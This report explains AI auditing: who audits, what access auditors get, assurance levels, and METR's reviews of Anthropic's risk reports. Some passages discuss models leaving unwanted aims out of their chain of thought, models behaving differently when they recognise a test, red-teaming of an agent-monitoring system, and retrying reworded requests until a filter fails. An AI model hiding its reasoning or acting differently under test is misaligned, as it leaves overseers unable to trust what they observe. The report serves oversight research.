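# What meaningful AI auditing requires: who audits, what they see, what they publish and how often

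## What an AI audit is

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, against stated criteria, carried out so that other people can rely on the result. The practice comes from older fields such as finance, health care and food safety, where outsiders depend on statements they cannot check for themselves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the example of the American car industry, where audits enforce safety and emissions rules, check the fuel-economy figures that manufacturers must disclose, and test the claims they volunteer to beat their competitors.

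AI has no settled equivalent yet. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) collected 341 academic audit studies from computing conferences between 2018 and 2022, and also looked at the work of journalists, law firms, regulators and consultancies. It found that only some AI audits led to the consequences the auditors wanted, such as a redesigned product or a new rule. Demand for audits is still growing. In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

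### Some basic vocabulary

Most AI audits centre on a model, a computer program that takes an input, such as a typed question, and produces an output, such as an answer. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that most current models learn from data; programmers do not write their rules by hand. This learning, called training, adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its maker's permission, so companies that keep their weights secret have good reason to fear theft.

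A system is the model and the software around it, such as filters that block some requests, tools like a web browser, and the chat window. The same model can refuse a request inside one system and answer it inside another. Outsiders often reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and receive replies. The model stays on the company's computers, and the outsider sees only what goes in and what comes out. When a company releases a new model, it commonly publishes a system card, which describes the system's properties and risks. "Model card" is an older name for much the same thing.

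Frontier AI is general-purpose AI at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the most capable systems.

### A running example

Suppose a company releases a frontier model and claims in its system card that the model complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for help with a cyberattack, and that its weights are well protected. Both claims may be true, but a bank that wants to build on the model cannot tell from the card.

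An employee from outside the team that ran the tests could check the claims, as could a firm that the company hires, a government institute, or a researcher with an ordinary paid account. What they would need to see depends on the claim. The researcher can partly check the first claim by sending requests and counting the replies that help. The account is useless for checking the second claim, which requires finding out which employees can copy the weights, reading the records of past incidents, talking to the security staff, and perhaps trying to steal the weights.

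The check also depends on whom it is for. The company's board wants to know what to repair, the bank wants to know whether to buy, and a regulator wants to know whether the company broke the law. Evidence that satisfies one of them may not satisfy the others. Someone must also decide how often to repeat the check, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

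### The parts of an audit

The most widely used vocabulary comes from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) apply to organisations of every sort and are not specific to AI, but their terms can be used for AI audits too. The auditee is the organisation being audited. The criteria are the requirements that the auditor compares with the evidence, which consists of records, statements of fact and other verifiable information. Each finding records whether the auditee meets a requirement, and the auditor draws a conclusion from the findings. The audit client is the person or body that asks for the audit, and need not be the auditee. The guidelines have no specific term for the people who later rely on the conclusion, such as the bank in the example.

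Audit criteria are harder to define than they may seem. "Fewer than 1 in 1,000" is incomplete because it doesn't specify which requests count. Blunt requests for a computer virus will probably yield a lower rate than requests in which the tester hides the purpose or splits the attack into harmless-looking steps. A reply that declines to write the attack but explains the weakness it would exploit could be counted as either a refusal or a failure. "Well protected" contains no criterion at all. The auditor could take one from a law, an industry standard or the company's own security policy, all of which ISO accepts, but a company with a weak policy can pass an audit against that policy.

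The auditor must also be separate from the work being audited. ISO asks auditors to be independent of the activity they examine wherever practicable, but acknowledges that this may not be possible in a small organisation. Birhane and colleagues require an auditor "operationally distinct" from the team that engineered the system, which still allows both to work for the same company.

Researchers disagree about what an audit's conclusion is for. Brundage and colleagues see its purpose as assurance, meaning justified confidence that information is accurate or that a company meets a standard. An assurance level can express the degree of that confidence. Birhane and colleagues want accountability, so they count an assessment as an audit only if it is meant to inform a consequential judgement about the technology. Their definition excludes an abstract study of fairness with no such judgement in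 view, however careful its measurements. The two aims often coincide, but they diverge when a company commissions an audit to reassure customers and nobody has to answer for the findings.

From here on, "audit" covers checks on both technology and process. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for checks on the technology and "assurance" for checks on both, partly because "audit" suggests something retrospective and punitive. That is a fair point about tone, but the narrower definition would leave much of the claim about weights outside the audit, since protecting weights depends heavily on who holds which keys and who notices when something goes wrong.

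### Verification and evaluation

Brundage and colleagues define verification as checking whether a particular claim is true, and evaluation as measuring or describing a property, whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. They use "assessment" for either activity or both, and treat an audit as one kind of assessment.

If a tester sends the example model 3,000 requests for help with cyberattacks and counts how often it complies, that is an evaluation, and its result is a rate. To verify the company's claim, the tester has to compare this rate with 1 in 1,000 and needs a rule for the comparison. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which one position stands until the evidence against it is strong enough. They liken this starting position to a legal presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it.

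The conclusion can depend on who carries the burden of proof. Suppose the tester presumes that the company is wrong and that the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher. At exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no compliance in *n* independent requests is 0.999ⁿ, which drops below the customary threshold of 5 per cent at *n* = 2,995. So 3,000 refusals out of 3,000 would overturn the presumption. If the model complied once, the tester would need about 4,740 requests in all, with no second compliance. If the tester instead presumes that the company is right, it would take seven compliances in 3,000 requests to reject the claim. A model at the claimed limit would comply three times on average, and the chance of seven or more compliances is about 3 per cent, against about 8 per cent for six or more. Any result from one to six therefore leaves the starting presumption in place, whichever it was.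 A larger sample narrows this band, but somebody still has to decide who carries the burden.

The arithmetic also assumes that the requests are a fair sample of those that matter and that the scoring is right. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) describes automated evaluations as scoring each item without direct human judgement, often by using another language model. If the scoring model mistakes 1 refusal in 500 for compliance, a model that never complies will have a measured compliance rate of 2 in 1,000. If the scoring model overlooks half of the harmful replies, the measured rate will be half the true one.

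Some verification involves no new measurement. An auditor can check whether the company tested the same version that customers use, read a sample of the replies behind the published figure, and ask whether the system card leaves out any test runs. Brundage and colleagues note that readers of public documents rarely have enough detail to judge whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. An auditor of the example company would use both kinds of work as evidence, and would then have to state whether the company meets the criteria.

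### What an audit is not

A company's own tests are the practice closest to an audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the company's staff can see far more of the system than most outsiders, but object that a company with an interest in the result lacks credibility when it reports one. Bringing in outsiders does not by itself turn testing into an audit. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described three functions of outside assessments: confirming a company's tests, examining its safety claims by different methods, and supplying expertise and capacity that it lacks. The Forum expressly left wider auditing practices aside. An outside biologist who designs a test because the company employs no biologists is helping with the company's own testing. To be an audit, that work would also need stated criteria and a conclusion that others can rely on.

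Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, often using techniques a malicious user would try. In March 2026 an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A company can use such findings to decide what to repair, and an auditor would want them as evidence. But judging whether the monitoring is good enough also requires a standard for what counts as enough. If a red team finds nothing, the result is even harder to interpret, because the system may be strong or the team may have lacked skill or time.

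Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, and it normally rests on an audit or a similar assessment. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes how notified bodies, which EU member states designate, assess whether certain high-risk AI systems conform to the EU's AI Act. An audit can also end without a certificate, for instance with a list of failures. The bank learns less from a certificate alone than from the audit behind it, because a pass does not show how narrow the criteria were.

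### "Internal" and "external"

Writers on AI audits use "internal" and "external" in contradictory ways. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor external only if it has no contractual relationship with the auditee, and internal otherwise. Verma and colleagues reserve "internal" for the organisation's own audit team, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) also uses the word for a function inside the company. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), "external audit" includes reviews that companies commission themselves.

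The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo yearly audits by independent auditors. Birhane and colleagues give these auditors as an example of internal auditors, while Cen and Alur list them as external. The "external" auditors that the six AI companies have promised to hire will also be internal under Birhane and colleagues' usage.

Classifying audits as first-, second- or third-party does not help much, because sources define the terms differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls a company's own audits first-party, those of its contractors second-party, and those of organisations with no contract third-party. An Illinois law quoted by Charnock and colleagues requires large frontier developers to "retain a third party" for a yearly independent audit, but a retained auditor has a contract and so would not be third-party under that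 definition. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) use "third party" for independent bodies engaged specifically to audit. They add that investigations by journalists, academics and nonprofits are not conventionally considered audits, although they have exposed serious failures. ISO classifies audits by the party on whose behalf the auditor acts, so a hired outsider can perform an internal audit.

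| Source | Employee of the auditee | Outsider under contract to the auditee | Outsider with no contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues | internal | internal | external |
| Verma and colleagues | internal | external | external |
| Cen and Alur | internal | external | third-party |
| *Addressing the regulatory gap* | first-party | second-party | third-party |
| ISO | internal | internal if acting on the auditee's behalf; external if, for example, a certification body | external, for example a government agency |
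| **Usage from here on** | **internal auditor** | **contracted external auditor** | **outside investigator** |

Raji and colleagues sensibly conclude that one should look at the specific arrangements of an audit and put little weight on its label. This report still needs labels, so from here on, an internal auditor is an employee of the auditee who works separately from the teams being examined. A contracted external auditor is an outside body that audits under an agreement with the auditee, whether or not it is paid. An outside investigator is a researcher, journalist or campaign group that examines a system without any agreement with its maker. A regulator is a government body that inspects under its own legal powers.

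Embedded auditors, a recent arrangement, are hard to classify. They belong to an outside body but work inside the AI company for a long period, with access close to an employee's. They count here as contracted external auditors because the company they examine does not employ them.

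## What an audit's conclusion covers

An audit's conclusion applies only to what the auditor examined, but readers can easily assume it covers more. Suppose an auditor tests the example company's public chatbot and finds that it complies with 1 in 2,000 requests for help with a cyberattack, half the limit the company claims. The chatbot combines a model that would comply with 1 in 20 such requests on its own with a filter that stops 99 per cent of the harmful replies. The auditor's figure is correct, but a customer who infers from it that the company has the risk of cyberattacks under control could be badly wrong, because the figure doesn't cover the model without the filter.

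Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a part or a simplified version of something as enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways it can happen.

### Four abstraction errors

Portfolio blindness means examining only the most visible or best-behaved system. AI companies run many models, including research models, previews for business partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. If the example company's engineers use the model without the filter, their version complies with 1 request in 20, and an audit of the chatbot would not cover that version. Auditors can reduce this risk by asking for access to systems the public never sees. In an early 2026 pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier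 Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Configuration drift occurs when the software or settings around a model change after the audit, or already differ from the ones the auditor tested. If the example company relaxes its filter so that it stops only 90 per cent of harmful replies, the chatbot's compliance rate rises to 1 in 200, five times the claimed limit, even though the model itself has not changed. Companies can miss such weaknesses themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that flags or blocks dangerous content. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An auditor who tested a correctly configured copy during those months could have approved a safeguard that was not fully working, whether or not a change of settings caused the gap.

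Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. If the chatbot gives a harmful reply to 1 in 2,000 harmful requests, a single request will almost certainly fail. But a program that rewords the request and tries 2,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful reply, assuming the attempts are independent. An attacker could also divide the work among several chats that each look innocent. An auditor who tests only the model may also judge a company too harshly, because strong controls can keep the risk low even when the model has worrying abilities.

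The last error is to assume that a company's secrets are secure because its product is. The example company may check every login, limit how fast customers can send requests and watch for abuse, yet keep its model's weights on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied them could run the model without the filter, at fifty times the claimed limit. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

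A statement with the right scope can still mislead. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

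### Should auditors examine the whole company?

Brundage and colleagues conclude that the company as a whole is the most important thing to audit. They want lead auditors to combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance, meaning how the company makes decisions and who answers for them. Hardware matters partly because records of computing use can reveal a large, unannounced training run. If a company cannot account for its computing use, it may have lost track of its activities or be hiding some of them. Knowing who wrote an internal document, and under what pressures, helps the auditor decide how far to trust it.

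They still consider narrower audits useful, provided the auditor states the assumptions that connect the findings to the rest of the company. METR (2025) also plans to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company "as an entity" instead of model by model.

There is some evidence that narrow audits have little effect. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) points to the audits of AI hiring tools required by a 2021 New York City law, which seem to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. But this shows only that an audit can be too narrow, and auditing a whole AI company has its own problems.

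One is cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a basic audit of one system would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A months-long audit that also looks at company practices would cost $1 million or more, and the most thorough kinds would cost several million dollars a year. These figures come from people who want more auditing. Brundage co-founded AVERI, a think tank that aims to make such audits effective and universal, as he explains in *The Launch of AVERI*. Skilled staff may be scarcer than money. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. That is roughly 28 person-weeks for one question, and a whole-company audit would have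 to answer many.

Another problem is that a company's overall "risk posture" is vague. An auditor can count a model's refusals, but there is no unit for measuring risk posture. If a company has excellent filters, mediocre protection for its weights and a good record of reporting incidents, there is no accepted way to combine those findings into one verdict. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for research on an "organizational safety and security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the company manages its risks adequately.

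The lack of agreed criteria seems the most serious objection. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, endorsed a complaint that regulators were proposing compulsory audits without clear guidance on how to do them. That guidance is still missing. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets companies design their own risk management and empowers government bodies to verify what they say about it. Stan reports that the six companies that promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 have set dates in January for their control standards. The auditors may therefore be hired before the standards are ready. They would then have to judge each company against its own policy, and two companies with very different policies could both pass.

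These objections are stronger against a single overall grade than against looking beyond the model. For now, an auditor can probably tell readers more by reaching separate conclusions on weight security, internal use of models and incident handling.

### What accountants promise

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. To give it, they test records, confirm balances with outside parties such as banks and examine the company's controls, then state that the accounts are fair in all important respects. To give limited assurance, they mostly question managers and look for inconsistent figures, then report only that they saw nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong.

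The two statements can sound alike to an outsider. "We found no evidence that the model helps with cyberattacks" is the weaker form, and it could be true because the model is safe or because the auditor barely looked. An auditor who writes "The model complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of these kinds" is making a claim about the model.

Even reasonable assurance guarantees less than many people suppose. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing. The public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors see their task as more limited. Fraud is harder to find than error because someone is hiding the evidence. Suppose the example company has 40 internal systems, one of which holds an unprotected copy of the weights. An auditor who picks ten systems at random has a 25 per cent chance of finding it, but no chance if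 the company picks the ten and wants to hide the copy.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence they can place in an audit's conclusions. A level describes the strength of the evidence, whether the findings are good or bad, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

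| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What auditors can rule out | Readiness as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of one system through an API; some internal documents; the company's own statements | Glaring errors in that system, but not deliberate deception | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; decision records; interviews across departments; repeats of some company tests | Carelessness and selective reporting in the areas sampled, but not sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
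| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine anything; continuous monitoring | Most errors and most concealment, but not deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; surprise inspections; several independent teams | Errors and deliberate deception, except by wholly new methods | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with heavy investment |

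The biggest step is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the areas they sample are typical. At AAL-3, they no longer have to accept the company's choice of what to show. AAL-4 goes further and is partly based on how arms control treaties are verified. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 might one day be needed to check compliance with an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

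The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, but it concedes that some other fields would not accept AAL-1 work as an audit. Calling it an audit may widen the expectations gap that the levels are meant to narrow, especially if readers see the word "audit" and miss the level.

A practical weakness of the scale is that each level combines duration, scope, access, methods and the auditor's independence, though a real review may score high on one and low on another.

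### Two reviews on the scale

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed whether the company's models might act on aims that nobody intended and so contribute to a catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic asked METR to review the argument, which centred on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes work that lasted from 20 August to 26 October. METR read the unredacted report and other internal material, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model and its training. To check Anthropic's answers, METR sought interviews with employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it wrote the review. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power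 had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

Anthropic first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. When METR pressed for detail, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to leave things out, and the people monitoring it then learn less from reading that reasoning.

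METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Opus 4 could in theory pursue unwanted aims without writing them down. It also thought the company had overstated how well it could rule out the model behaving differently when it recognised a test.

Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. The grade seems fair, if slightly generous, because AAL-1 also calls for auditors to run their own tests, and METR used measurements of Claude models that it had made earlier for other purposes. The follow-up questions revealed an honest mistake, which is about what one can hope for at this level. A company determined to mislead METR could probably have done so, because the only check on the written answers was one employee's account. The review also does not cover risks other than sabotage by the model, such as criminals misusing it or hackers stealing its weights.

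METR had much more evidence for its 2026 study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

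With this evidence, METR could also disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes close to AAL-2 in the depth of its evidence, but its scope is too narrow. An AAL-2 auditor would also have to examine safeguards, decisions to release models and other company practices. METR's main estimate also depends on how one reads the data. A comparison using only Anthropic's models suggested that test scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the figure fell to 1.4 when other developers' models were included. Outsiders cannot settle the matter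 themselves because, as the report discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

As of early December 2026, no auditor or company appears to have announced a full AAL-2 audit, although Brundage and colleagues had expected that level to be ready by mid-2026. The METR study is probably the closest to one.

New reviews have not always gone deeper than earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They ran no tests or interviews, so the review falls short of AAL-1.

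Reading documents can still be enough to expose a weak argument, because an auditor needs far less evidence to show that a company has not made its case than to show that its models are safe. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research. METR explains that the model had become too capable for most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

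### The running example on the scale

An auditor could conclude different things about the example company's two claims at each level. In a three-week AAL-1 audit, the auditor could send the chatbot 3,000 requests and, if it refused them all, report that this version, with the filter in place on those dates, met the claimed limit for these kinds of requests. The auditor could say little about the weights except that the company has a security policy and that its staff say they follow it.

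At AAL-2 the auditor would also check that customers get the same model and filter that the testers used. For the weights, the auditor would sample the records of who can copy them, read reports of past incidents and interview security staff. The auditor could then reasonably conclude that the company followed its access policy in the systems examined, but could still miss an unprotected copy on another system. Finding such a copy reliably would take the wider powers of AAL-3, and finding one that the company had worked hard to hide might take AAL-4.

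The evidence the bank needs depends on what it plans to do. If it wants a chatbot for routine customer questions and will add its own filter, AAL-1 evidence about refusals may be enough for a first decision. If it plans to give the company confidential data, it should ask for AAL-2 evidence about security, including the security of the systems that hold the data, because protecting the model weights well does not guarantee that customers' files are safe. A regulator that suspects the company of lying would need AAL-3 or AAL-4, neither of which Brundage and colleagues considered feasible in January 2026.

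## Internal auditors: the case for and against

An employee of the example company may already have access that an outside auditor would have to spend months negotiating. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) argues for internal auditors on the grounds that they see more than outsiders, can act before a product reaches the public, and can change how engineers work. If these claims are true, internal auditors should find and fix more problems than outsiders do.

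### What insiders can do

Internal auditors usually see more than outside auditors. Raji and colleagues wrote in 2020 that outsiders could access only a model's outputs, for example through an API, because companies often protect training data and unfinished models as trade secrets. An employee allowed to inspect all 40 of the example company's internal systems should find the unprotected copy of the weights, provided the company's list of systems is complete. An outsider checking ten at random would probably miss it. The difference in access has shrunk since then because some companies now let METR examine internal models. Insiders can also be slow to find problems. Anthropic, for example, took eleven months to notice the gap in its classifier.

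Internal auditors can also act earlier. Outside audits tend to come after release, when a system may already have harmed people, whereas an internal auditor can start while the product is still a proposal that the company could abandon. But internal auditors may not have much time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* puts major model releases roughly 110 days apart and a rapid internal review at six to eight weeks. At that pace, one review would take up 40 to 50 per cent of the time between releases.

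Acting early also requires someone to accept a delay. Schuett (2023) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4. He thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in the risk assessment, and that fixing them could have taken weeks or months more. He argues that such a delay would benefit society and perhaps OpenAI too, though an executive whose competitor is about to launch may disagree.

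Internal auditors can plausibly change how engineers work, but there is little evidence that they do. If an internal auditor finds that nobody recorded where the training data came from, they can make the team write the missing record and press for a rule that future teams keep one, whereas an outside auditor can only recommend these steps. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, which compared audited and unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the result reflects managers' perceptions rather than measured risk. Other studies link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though not at AI companies.

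Even if insiders have all these advantages, the case for internal auditors also depends on whether they are willing to report what they find and whether somebody with power over the engineers will act on it. Most of the disagreement about internal auditors is about these two conditions.

### The 2020 framework

Internal auditing dates from the 1930s, and the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global association, published guidance on auditing AI in 2017 and 2018. Among AI researchers, though, the idea of internal AI auditing comes mainly from Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. They proposed a five-stage audit that a company's own staff would carry out during product development, using the company's ethical principles as the criteria.

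| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the product is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who builds the product and how; interview them; start listing possible failures | Map of the people involved; map of the development process; interview findings |
| Collecting artefacts | Check which records exist and ask for the missing ones | Checklist; model cards; datasheets, which describe the data |
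| Testing | Try to make the product fail, starting with the most serious risks | Test results; chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and plan repairs with the engineers | Updated risk analysis; repair plan; design history file; summary report |

The paper follows an imaginary consultancy as it audits a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile and a tool that screens families for possible child abuse. During scoping, the consultancy finds that the booth can do little worse than annoy or exclude customers, while the screening tool could contribute to a death or break up a family.

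During mapping, the auditors begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and what each failure would cause. For example, the booth might not recognise the smiles of some autistic people, or of people from cultures with different habits of smiling. The datasheet collected at the next stage shows that about 78 per cent of the faces in the data belong to people aged 45 or under, so the auditors have reason to test older faces separately. Testing confirms that the detector works less well for some groups. At the reflection stage, the company could retrain the detector on more varied faces and then launch the booth, but it might cancel the screening tool altogether.

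The design history file, an idea borrowed from medical devices, gathers all these records so that someone can later reconstruct why the company made each decision. It could also help an outside auditor, and Raji and colleagues present internal audits as a complement to outside scrutiny.

The framework does not cover how a company should choose which products to audit, and it sets no threshold for acceptable performance. Its worked example is fictional, so the framework provides no evidence that real internal auditors would find more than outsiders.

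Later work moved from single products to whole companies, and from ethical principles towards catastrophic risk. Schuett pointed out that "internal audit" has a narrower meaning in corporate governance, where it refers to a permanent team that reports to the board of directors and evaluates how well the company manages its risks. The auditors in the 2020 framework instead present their findings to company leaders and product teams.

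### The three lines model

The narrower meaning comes from a scheme, used by many banks and other large companies, that divides responsibility for risk among three lines. The people in the first line build and run the product and are responsible for its risks. At the example company, they are the engineers who train the model, build the filter and test both. The second line, such as a risk or compliance team, helps and challenges the engineers. The third line is internal audit, which does none of this work and checks whether the other two lines are doing it properly.

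Suppose the company's chief risk officer tells the board that the chatbot complies with 1 in 2,000 harmful requests. The head of internal audit would tell the board how far to trust that figure. It might be unreliable, for example, because the engineers tested only bluntly worded requests.

Internal audit reports to the board, usually through its audit committee, because the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but most directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. If the auditors also reported to those executives, their reports would not give the board an independent check on what the executives say. The board can also replace senior executives, which auditors cannot do.

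Schuett's example of this problem is OpenAI's 2023 crisis, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Some directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett concedes it is hard to tell what, if anything, an internal audit function would have changed.

In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those familiar with the model said their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics argue that companies reward the first line for profit, that the second line sees only what the first chooses to show it, and that spreading responsibility can leave nobody in charge. These are good reasons to doubt that adopting the model on paper makes a company safer, but weaker reasons to have no third line, since the first two would still have the same faults and nobody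 would be checking them.

### A proposal for frontier AI companies

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (December 2025) sets out four practical choices: what to audit, who does the work, how often, and with what information.

The auditors could examine the model, the systems around it, or the way the company makes decisions. Testing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Ordinary IT auditors know how to check access controls and incident response, and their findings last longer, but the board can't learn from them how dangerous the model is. Checking how the company makes decisions is cheapest and can be the most misleading. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, yet it left known weaknesses unrepaired and hackers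 exploited them. Combining all three levels costs the most, but the proposal rates it the most resilient because evidence at one level can expose a failure at another.

A company can staff its internal audit function with employees, an outside firm or a mixture. Employees know the company well and can work without sending secrets outside, but outsiders may not believe them. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it needs sensitive data, and its judgement may suffer if it also sells consultancy to the company. The proposal's preferred option is a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. This person can keep the most sensitive material inside while using skills the internal team lacks. A company can also change its arrangement over time. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced function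 in 2018, then used a mixture, and had a largely in-house team by 2024.

If the outside specialists in the mixed arrangement never see the underlying evidence, their names may make an audit more credible without making it much more reliable. The proposal's own example, METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, shows this weakness, because METR depended heavily on the company's answers to its questions.

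The proposal's baseline is a yearly audit, which suits boards and decision procedures because they change slowly. It reserves quarterly audits for the fastest-moving risks or the aftermath of a serious incident, and unscheduled reviews for surprises. Automatic checks of things like access controls could run continuously. Every interview and request for records takes engineers and safety staff away from other work, so more auditing isn't always better.

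The last choice concerns four kinds of information. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, is fairly safe to share, and the proposal argues most clearly for unrestricted access to it. Procedural information describes how controls should work, while operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows whether they work that way. Auditors need technical information, including the weights, logs and code, to test a model or its security, but it would do the most damage if it leaked. The proposal suggests secure rooms and time-limited access for this material. If a company still refuses access, the auditor should give only limited assurance and explain what was missing.

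These recommendations seem sensible, but they rest on professional standards and experience in other industries. The proposal reports no trial at a frontier AI company.

### Objections and replies

An internal auditor's salary and promotion come from the company, and a finding that delays a release may anger colleagues as well as managers. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that recent firings at OpenAI expose the dangers of self-policing. The usual reply is that auditors should report directly to the board and that their pay should not depend on releasing models. An auditor who reports to the board should be better protected than most of the AI whistleblowers Koch helps to speak out. Both measures help against pressure from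 a particular executive, but neither helps much if the board itself wants the release.

Schuett adds that internal audit could protect other employees. An engineer who fears dismissal for opposing a release could go to the auditors, who could tell the board without making dangerous technical details public. This would only work if the engineer trusted the auditors to keep a confidence.

Groupthink is harder to deal with because it requires no bad intentions. Few people understand both auditing and frontier models, so a company may recruit its auditors from the teams they will examine. Those auditors may share the teams' assumptions, or even judge controls they helped design. The December 2025 proposal recommends a cooling-off period before auditors examine their own past work. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of affected groups to take part in the ethical review. Including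 these people seems more promising than a cooling-off period, which does little to change how auditors think.

Companies can also hide what their internal auditors find. Raji and colleagues argue that the documents from an internal audit can later help outsiders, but outsiders can use them only if the company hands them over. Hiring outside auditors does not necessarily solve the problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that none committed the company to letting external evaluators report without interference.

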